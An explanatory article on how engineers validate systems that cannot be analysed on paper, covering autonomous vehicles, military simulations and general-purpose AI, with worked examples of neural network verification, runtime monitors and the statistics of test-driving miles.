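# Validating AI systems that cannot be analysed: what autonomous vehicles and military simulations teach

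## What validation means, and why these three kinds of system are compared

Validation is the process of finding out whether a system, or a model of one, is adequate to the real world for its intended use. Engineers have long done much of this work on paper. They calculate the load on a bridge from its drawings, or prove from the text of a program that it can never enter a forbidden state, and then test to confirm the result. This is not possible for analytically intractable systems, whose relevant behaviour nobody can in practice derive or prove from their descriptions. People have to run these systems and observe what they do.

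Driverless cars, the large computer simulations that armed forces use to study wars that have not happened, and general-purpose AI models are all intractable in this sense. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are used for many tasks that nobody specified in advance. Car makers and defence ministries were deciding when to trust intractable systems before chatbots became common. How much of their practice applies to general-purpose AI depends on what exactly they were checking, and the terms for these checks need to be used carefully.

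### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose a route planner is specified to estimate driving times by dividing the length of each stretch of road by the speed limit and adding up the results. A tester who works out a few routes by hand and gets the same totals is doing verification, which means checking that a system or model meets its stated specification. Another tester does validation by comparing the estimates with a log of real journeys, and may find that every rush-hour estimate is twenty minutes short, even though the sums are right, because the specification left out traffic. After looking at both sets of results, an ambulance service accepts the planner for scheduling routine hospital transfers at night but rejects it for sending crews to emergencies. Accepting it for the night transfers is accreditation, an official decision that a model is acceptable for one stated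 purpose.

The log of real journeys is the referent, meaning the data, theory or expert knowledge about the real world that people compare a model against. Scheduling transfers at night is the intended use, meaning the specific task someone plans to rely on the model for. The planner makes the same errors in both uses but is valid for only one of them, so calling a model "validated" makes sense only if the use is stated.

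Official definitions tie validation to an intended use. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the US Department of Defense's standing instruction on simulations, defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its specific intended use. That definition was written for models. A car doesn't represent anything, so the question for a whole system is how well it performs. In *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems*, Mesmer, Shapiro and colleagues (2022) define validation as determining that an artifact will perform its intended task in the environment where it is deployed. They contrast this with checking a bolt's tightness, which anyone can do with a torque wrench and hardly any judgement. Because a machine's makers may only partly understand its surroundings, they hold that engineers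 should use evidence to argue that it will do its job, rather than try to prove it. Safety engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case.

### How engineers assure conventional critical software

The conventional method for software whose failure can kill ties every requirement to a piece of code and every piece of code to a test. Engineers often draw this method as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole system, through requirements for subsystems and single software units, to the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of single units, then of units joined together, then of the complete system. Each test checks the software against the requirements at the same height on the left arm.

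Suppose a car must stop within a certain distance. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the brake controller respond within so many milliseconds, a programmer writes a function to meet it, and a unit test times the function. Later a test driver measures the stopping distance on a track. An auditor can trace the original requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. The auditor will also find any code that serves no requirement and any requirement that has no test.

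The amount of this work a function needs depends on the danger. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems. For each critical function, engineers rate the probability of exposure to a hazard, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the possible harm. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and functions at level D require the most rigorous development and verification.

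A proof can establish more than tests can. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. This provides a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The guarantee is limited to what the specification covers, but it holds for every run of the program, including runs that no tester thought of.

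All this depends on somebody having written down what each part should do. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for a research programme at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, uses two braking systems to show where the method stops working. In one, an electronic link carries the driver's command to the brakes. In the other, the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision, using a vision sensor, a trained neural network and a controller that learns how the vehicle behaves. Neema concluded that engineers could assure the safety of the manual system but not the automated one.

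### Learning-enabled systems

The automated brake is a learning-enabled system, meaning that at least one of its components gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. One such component makes the whole vehicle learning-enabled too. The term came into use with the programme that Neema ran, also called Assured Autonomy, which DARPA (2017) announced in August of that year. DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, describes learning-enabled components as those whose behaviour comes from knowledge that they acquire and update through a learning process.

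Engineers use learned components because vehicles must work in highly uncertain environments, and it is very hard to design a correct algorithm for every situation, according to Vanderbilt University's project page *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Developers instead collect data and train a general-purpose component, typically a neural network, to do the job, but the training data cannot cover every case either.

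The boundary that matters for testing runs between learned and written behaviour, and the label "AI" does not mark it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI, such as expert systems and theorem provers, as "just software" that standard testing methods can handle. Learned models differ because they have very many parameters, and those parameters generally have no plain interpretation in terms of the problem. (The guidebook also warns that "model" means two things. In simulation a model is a representation of something, such as a tank or a storm; in machine learning it is the trained program itself.)

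Some systems go on learning after release, and the evidence for these also goes out of date. DARPA observes that existing assurance methods assume a deployed system does not learn and evolve. That objection does not apply to a network frozen before release, though it may still meet situations unlike anything in its training data. The V is still useful in both cases. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) places the newer methods on the same diagram, from safer training at the design stage to monitoring in the field, and calls for no radical change in the engineering process. However, it finds no framework for judging how thorough or effective those methods are.

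### Where analysis breaks down

A formal proof about a system needs three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, label S, E and Φ. S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment, and Φ (phi) is the property that the system should have. In logical notation the claim to be proved is

E, S ⊨ Φ

or in words, "in environment E, system S satisfies property Φ". A verification tool returns yes or no, and with a no it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation. For a driverless car, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out, the system is the whole vehicle, and the machine-learned model is a component inside it. Trouble with any one of the inputs can make a system intractable.

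A vision component has no complete specification. It has to tell people from other objects, and nobody can write down in mathematics which arrangements of pixels are a person. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. Seshia and colleagues propose leaving the component unspecified and specifying how the vehicle must behave. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state precisely and does not mention neural networks. This helps, but only with the part of driving that can be described by distances and speeds. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, and that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult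 to turn into requirements.

Some systems cannot be analysed because the calculation is too large, even when the description of the system is complete and every number in the network is on file. Each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. A system with 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proof tools cope by treating large groups of states as one, which works when the system has a regular structure. Neema's illustrative targets for Assured Autonomy started in 2017 at just over ten dimensions (roughly, the quantities that describe the system's state), with no entry for learned components, and rose to a hundred dimensions and four to six learned components in the final phase. DARPA (2020) reported early signs of progress after the first eighteen months. Borg and colleagues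 were already writing about networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, a far larger number, although parameters and dimensions measure different things.

A car in rush-hour traffic is hard to verify formally because there is no adequate model of its surroundings. Unlike a device driver, the small program that runs a printer or a disk, the car has no well-defined interface with its environment, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the variables that matter. Formal verification usually deals with this by letting the modelled environment do more than the real one could, so that a proof covers every real case and some impossible ones. In traffic, the tool then reports too many crashes that could never occur, such as a collision with a pedestrian who crosses the road at the speed of a train. Leaving real possibilities out of the model is worse. Leahy and colleagues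 stress the "unknown unknowns" that designers neither anticipate nor understand, and a proof that omits them can be correct for the model but is not guaranteed to hold on a real street.

Faster computers help with the calculation, but they don't help when nobody knows how to write the specification or when the model leaves out a hazard.

### Why cars, combat simulations and general-purpose AI belong together

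A driverless car faces all of these obstacles, but it has two advantages. People can count its gravest harms, which are crashes, injuries and deaths, and they can compare its record with that of human drivers. DARPA's 2017 announcement describes a standard based on this comparison, "equivalent levels of safety", which requires an autonomous system to be at least as safe as the human-operated one it replaces. Physical trials establish the system's accident rate for the comparison. It is therefore clear what evidence is needed, but DARPA warns that trials alone would have to run into the millions and might take decades.

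A large combat simulation presents nearly the reverse problem. It may contain no learning. People wrote its rules, and testers can verify the code against them in the ordinary way, but thousands of units interact in it, and no one can solve it on paper. Validation is harder still, because it needs a referent, which the Department of Defense defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing modelled. Records of test firings provide this knowledge for a missile's flight. But there is no record of outcomes for a war between two states that have never fought, with weapons that nobody has used in battle, so analysts have to rely on theory, partial data and expert judgement. David Hall, a long-serving analyst of US Navy simulations, treats comparison with test data and comparison with expert opinion as the two working forms of validation, but only the second is available for a future war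 as a whole.

General-purpose AI is opaque in the way an autonomous vehicle is, but on a larger scale. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that some language models have billions of parameters. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons that include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and a complex dependence on the training data. As a result, it says, testers cannot safely generalise from particular tests. Its first edition left the special problems of generative AI to later editions. For many tasks, general-purpose AI also lacks a referent, as combat simulations do. A tester can check a model's arithmetic against the right answers, but there is no record of correct outcomes for advice on a merger or a plan for a new kind of experiment, and often no agreed unit for measuring the harm if the advice is bad.

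*Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) set a precedent for carrying methods between fields in this way by applying the car industry's simulation-based testing to defence. That transfer was easier because an autonomous military vehicle is still a vehicle. A language model has less in common with a car, so the similarity has to be shown for each method.

### Narrowing the claim

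Nobody can show that a car is safe everywhere or that a simulation is right about war in general, so practitioners in both fields validate smaller claims. For cars, they do this mainly by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition that covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, a manufacturer might claim only that its system drives safely on dry motorways in daylight.

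For simulations, the Department of Defense asks for a detailed statement of intended use. The statement must specify the class of problem, such as a decision on whether to field a weapon; how analysts will run the simulation, for instance many times with random variation; and the kind of output they will rely on. Hall concludes that analysts should carry out only the checks that the intended use requires. This saves money, but it also means that a simulation that passed its checks for one study provides little assurance for the next if the intended use is different.

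In the notation above, an operational design domain narrows E, the environments in which the claim must hold, and an intended use narrows Φ, the properties that matter. Either restriction makes an intractable problem smaller, but someone must then notice when the system leaves the conditions the claim covers. Seshia and colleagues want a vehicle to check its own assumptions as it drives, and report that engineers can extract checkable assumptions in simple cases. Someone must also decide how to respond when the conditions change. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous roads.

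A general-purpose model is hard to validate this way because its appeal is that it isn't limited to a defined set of uses. A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters can state that intended use and test for it, but the company that trained the model and released it to the public has no single use to state.

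## Why proof and code coverage do not carry over to learned components

A narrow claim about a learned component still needs evidence. For conventional software whose failure can kill, the strongest evidence comes from mathematical proof and from structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Structural coverage means almost nothing for a neural network. Proof still works, and its tools have improved greatly since 2017, but it needs a specification, which most learned components lack.

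### Structural coverage

Suppose an aircraft's computer is supposed to sound an alarm if another aircraft is near and closing, or if the pilot presses a test button. Two tests, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't, can run every line of this program. But both tests may still pass if the programmer made a serious mistake, such as forgetting to check whether the other aircraft is closing.

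Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter measure. It requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Near? | Closing? | Button pressed? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | sounds |
| no | yes | no | silent |
| yes | no | no | silent |
| yes | no | yes | sounds |

The top two rows differ only in whether the other aircraft is near, so they show that nearness matters. The third row exposes the forgotten words, because the faulty program would sound the alarm there. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires MC/DC where a failure would be catastrophic. In the presentation *Assured Autonomy: Problems and Possible Solutions*, Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute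 of Standards and Technology put verification at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

The code of a neural network contains almost no decisions of this kind. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it then passes on the total if that is positive and zero otherwise, a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The program repeats these steps for every unit, so a single photograph of an empty road runs every line. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the network would be useless, but the same photograph would still give 100% coverage.

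Testers can instead measure neuron coverage, which is how many units their tests have switched on. Kuhn considers this an indirect measure with no clear relation to accuracy. A few inputs may be enough to switch each of 300 units on and off at least once, but those units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, each giving a different formula from input to output.

Kuhn proposes measuring coverage of the inputs. Testers describe each input by a few features and count the combinations of feature values in the data. His example is a program that looks for aeroplanes in satellite images, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, while a model trained on the smaller northern set did just as well on southern ones. He attributes this to a difference in coverage: 12% of the pairs of feature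 values in the northern images never occurred in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. This measure is more informative than code coverage, but it depends on testers choosing the features that matter.

### The missing specification

Coverage of any kind only records which cases the testers tried. They also need to know the right answer in each case, and a proof needs a rule that gives the right answer in every case. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that developers of a learned system never state such a rule. They choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever these imply. Ten thousand photographs labelled "pedestrian" don't settle whether the word covers a man in a wheelchair or a child half hidden by a parked van.

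Researchers in verification have mostly worked around this with a property called robustness, which says that small changes to an input should cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f and a chosen input x̂ as

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small numbers and the double bars measure distance. For a photograph, ε might allow every pixel to become very slightly lighter or darker. Nobody has to define a pedestrian, because the property only compares the network's answers with each other.

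Proving that a network is robust to small changes in an image is a weak substitute for proving that it is correct. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust, yet it misses every pedestrian. And if a pedestrian in the photograph takes one step to the left, so many pixels change that the new image falls far outside the region the proof covers. Engineers would like a claim about all the images the camera will capture in use, but as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, that set usually has no precise mathematical definition. They usually draw a small region around each training example instead and hope that the regions together are representative.

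Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical measurements. If a network receives the distance and direction of another aircraft, an engineer can require that it never output "clear of conflict" when that aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is why so much work on proving properties of neural networks began with collision avoidance.

### The verification problem, worked by hand

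Once there is a specification, the problem is easy to state. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A counterexample is then an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

Take a toy steering network with one input and two ReLUs. The input x is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, with negative values to the left. The output y is the strength of the steering correction:

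h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Let X be every position from −1 to 1, and call the output safe if y is at most 1.5.

The quickest method is to calculate interval bounds for the network over the whole range of x. As x runs from −1 to 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is bounded between 0 and 2. The upper bound exceeds the limit, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for the units sharing an input. Here the calculation adds the largest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 1, to the largest value of h₂, which occurs at x = −1, but the car can't be in both places at once.

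Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are four cases. If only h₁ is on, x is positive and y = x. If only h₂ is on, x is negative and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1. The other two cases can occur only at x = 0, where y = 0. The largest possible output is therefore 1, and the claim holds. But the number of cases doubles with each added ReLU, so ten ReLUs have 1,024 cases and 300 have 2³⁰⁰.

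Modern tools mostly work between these extremes, by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Over this range h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without splitting it into cases. But at x = 0 the lines allow an output of 1 where the true output is 0, and in a deep network such overestimates build up from layer to layer. When the bound becomes too loose, the tool divides the input range, or splits a few of the ReLUs, and bounds each piece separately.

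### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses the practical question of how much splitting a tool can avoid. It first proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. This means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but in the worst case, every known method guaranteed to find one if it exists takes exponentially longer as networks grow.

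The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and computer scientists already knew them to be NP-complete. Katz and colleagues represented true as 1 and false as 0, and noticed that a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Joining enough of these together gives a network that can produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to verify.

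Their algorithm, Reluplex, puts off splitting ReLUs into on and off cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent, looks for values that satisfy all the other constraints, and then repairs the inconsistencies. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed all the others as on or off.

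Katz and colleagues tried this on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table. The table took up more than 2 GB, a concern on certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took five measurements such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice.

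The networks each had 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Reluplex took just under eight hours in total to prove that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with the intruder directly ahead. A property about distant, slower intruders took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four others. Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove one property of a single network and could not settle another.

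Two of the failed proofs show how much depends on the specification. One property said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. Engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was at fault. In the other case, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulation. The developers planned to retrain that network.

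Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. That proof would also need a model of how the aircraft move, which they left for later work. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

Verification tools now compete every year on common problems and hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools for 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.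 The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, each now with a time limit of 116 seconds.

The problems vary enormously in network size, and the set of inputs varies with them:

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs that the proof must cover | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | Ranges of five flight measurements | The advice meets a written rule |
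| safeNLP | 4 thousand | A box around reworded versions of a sentence | The sentence keeps its class |
| Vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | A small photograph with every pixel changed by up to 1/255 | The label stays the same |
| MetaRoom | 466 thousand to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | The object's label stays the same |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | A photograph with between one pixel and all 150,528 pixels changed | The label stays the same |

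The table lists tasks set for the tools, and a tool may fail on any of them. It also shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof is, since a proof about a network with 138 million parameters may cover only changes to one pixel of one photograph.

Transformers, the design behind large language models, appear only in small versions. The two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. The safeNLP problems, which come closest to a chatbot, involve users asking whether they are talking to a machine or asking for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes this list as input. If the numbers for a reworded question fall outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that question.

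Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be certified on far fewer images than they classify correctly. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six such image classifiers. One classifies 83.5% of the standard test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66% as correct under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy was 35%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the tool left about 5% of 60,000 tasks undecided.

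The tools are software and have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems with known answers to catch mistakes. Because of rounding, whether a counterexample extremely close to the limit counts can also depend on the software that runs the network. Some entrants use statistical methods for larger networks, but these give only probabilistic guarantees, not proofs.

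### Exact agreement on a grid: safety nets

Proving ten properties of a collision-avoidance network leaves most of its behaviour unchecked. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, set a much stricter requirement, that the system match the original table's advice exactly at every point. They met it without a verification tool by running the trained network on every entry, comparing its advice with the table's, and storing all the mistakes in a smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

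One version handles horizontal manoeuvres and the other handles vertical ones. Both are simplified research versions of the real systems. The horizontal version has 40 networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, and they gave the right advice at 99.65% of about 2.2 million grid points. The vertical version has nine networks, each with five such layers, and they gave the right advice at 97.77% of about 36 million points. With the safety nets added, the horizontal version takes up about 5 MB and the vertical version about 223 MB, compared with at least 4 GB for a full table.

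The guarantee covers every point on the grid. Between grid points, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous range to future work. Other researchers verified continuous regions with an earlier design, but only for a reduced problem with fixed aircraft speeds. The new horizontal version also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Covering the real system's full range would require about 1.2 billion points for each of its parts.

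The safety net works because somebody had already computed a table of the right answers for every situation, and the network is a compressed version of that table. Even a very bad network would pass, though it would need a larger safety net. Whether the table's advice prevents collisions has to be validated separately. No table lists the right answer for every image a car's camera might see, so safety nets can't be extended to pedestrian detection.

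### Steering between the test conditions

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four networks to steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 20 mph, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, up to 340 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions, and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

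The difficulty was to describe fog as a set of inputs. They took two images from exactly the same position in the simulator, one clear and one foggy, and defined every blend between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it shows the full fog. An image contains thousands of pixels, but only s varies, so a tool can handle such a large network. They used straight-line bounds to calculate how far any blend could move the steering at each position along the road, letting s differ between positions, and averaged the results. A network passed if this average stayed below a steering error that would take the car out of its lane within 1.85 seconds.

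On the highway, the proofs agreed with simulated driving in all six combinations of network and bad weather. Ghalan and colleagues had chosen the 1.85-second figure by looking at when cars left the lane on that same road, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They kept the figure for the arterial road, where proof and driving agreed in four cases out of six. In the other two, the car drove safely in fog and at night, but the proof failed because the calculation found harmful patterns in which the strength of the fog or darkness varied from place to place. No simulated drive had included such a pattern.

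Their most interesting result concerns the arterial network trained only in clear weather. Its calculated steering error in full fog was 69% of the limit, so a check of that condition alone would have passed it. At 41% fog the error just exceeded the limit, and they conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But the car had left its lane on every lap in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, and a worse result at 41% doesn't explain that. Nobody had yet driven the car in 41% fog.

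The blends also only approximate weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so an even mixture of a clear image and a foggy one doesn't look quite like thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it with random variation over time, which two fixed images can't capture. They conclude that the modelling of disturbances, rather than the mathematics of solving the problem, limits formal methods here.

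### Aviation guidance

Aviation regulators have not found a general replacement for MC/DC. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, Issue 02. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the paper extends the V-shaped development process into a W by adding steps for training a model and verifying the result. EASA asks for limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, and for evidence that the model behaves stably throughout its operational design domain. EASA also concedes that the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

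A proposed Issue 03, still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026, widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the agency favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning.

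Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted selected machine-learning applications into the conventional process up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. At that level, DO-178C requires only that tests run every statement, and a single input to a network runs them all. MC/DC is required at level A. Christensen and colleagues say that standard methods are not enough for levels above C.

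### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building systems from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the earlier notation, the world model is E and the specification is Φ. The co-authors include Sanjit Seshia, whose earlier paper supplied that notation, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

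Proponents of safety guarantees based on a world model argue that testing can never rule out a failure in a situation nobody tried, and that this matters more as systems become more capable. The world model need not be perfect, since it can include uncertainty, and the guarantee can then be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Because the assumptions are written down, other people can inspect and criticise them, whereas an ordinary trained network offers nothing comparable to inspect.

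Sceptics accept the logic of formal proof but doubt that anyone can supply the world model and specification it needs. A pedestrian detector has neither, because there is no complete model of a street and no mathematical definition of a pedestrian. Kroll and Berzins warned that formal guarantees for AI rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change over time.

Recent work supports the advocates' claims about the verifier. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was written largely by an AI coding assistant that two researchers at Stony Brook University directed over two months. If AI can help to build a leading verifier that quickly, proofs should keep getting easier to produce. Similar progress is harder to see on the other two parts, the specification and the model of the environment. Safety nets had a complete specification because the table already existed.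 The steering proofs had a usable model of fog only inside a simulator, and the ACAS Xu engineers wrote a property that they later decided they didn't want. The approach therefore looks promising for closed problems with measurable inputs, but much less so for a car in a city or a chatbot that can be asked anything.

### Runtime monitors

Engineers can also check a learned component while it operates. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the component's inputs or outputs and switches to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. The monitor is usually small and conventional enough to verify by standard methods. A monitor on an automated brake might compare the network's decisions with a radar reading and apply the brakes itself if an object comes too close. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor catches dangerous errors and that the backup is safe, rather than that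 the network is always right.

A monitor can only check what it can measure. It is easy to write one that rejects impossible steering angles or speeds outside the operational design domain. But a monitor that must detect when the camera has missed a pedestrian needs its own way of detecting pedestrians. If that is another neural network, it is as hard to validate as the first, and both may fail on the same image. A monitor that reacts to anything unusual will catch more errors, but it will also interrupt the system when nothing is wrong.

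There may also be too little time for the monitor to detect an error and the backup to correct it. In the simulation by Ghalan and colleagues, a steady steering error of less than one degree uses up the car's margin in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph. The same formula gives about 0.6 seconds at 60 mph.

The backup must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. A car can often slow down and pull over, though not always in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. A collision-avoidance system that detects a fault and switches itself off leaves the pilot without advice just when another aircraft is approaching.

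## What test miles and road records can establish

A car maker that cannot prove its software safe can still drive the car, count the crashes and compare the total with that of human drivers. The tester doesn't have to define a pedestrian or model the street. The method works whether the software uses written rules or trained weights, because the tester looks only at what the car does. But fatal crashes are rare, even among human drivers, so counting enough of them takes an enormous amount of driving.

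### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of failing in every mile, and a failure in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability that it gets through n miles without failing is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A clean run may mean that the car is safe, or only that it was lucky. To limit the part played by luck, testers make the run so long that a car with failure rate r would complete it at most 5% of the time:

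e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, anyone who wants to claim fewer than one failure per million miles at 95% confidence needs three million miles without a failure. At 99% confidence, they need 4.6 million. If the car fails once during the test and the testers don't change the software, they can still make the claim at 95% confidence, but they need 4.7 million miles in total.

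The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

### The miles needed to compare death rates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to American roads. Human driving there resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in the six years to 2015.

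The test would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Real fleets will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to measure a death rate. With x deaths on record, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. Bringing the margin down to 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, testers need

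n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate, λ is the fleet's true rate, and z depends on how sure the testers want to be of detecting a real difference. For a fleet that is 20% safer, 5 billion miles give only an even chance of detecting it (z = 0), and an 80% chance (z = 0.84) takes 11 billion. For a fleet that is 5% safer the figure is 215 billion.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
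|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling autonomous cars.

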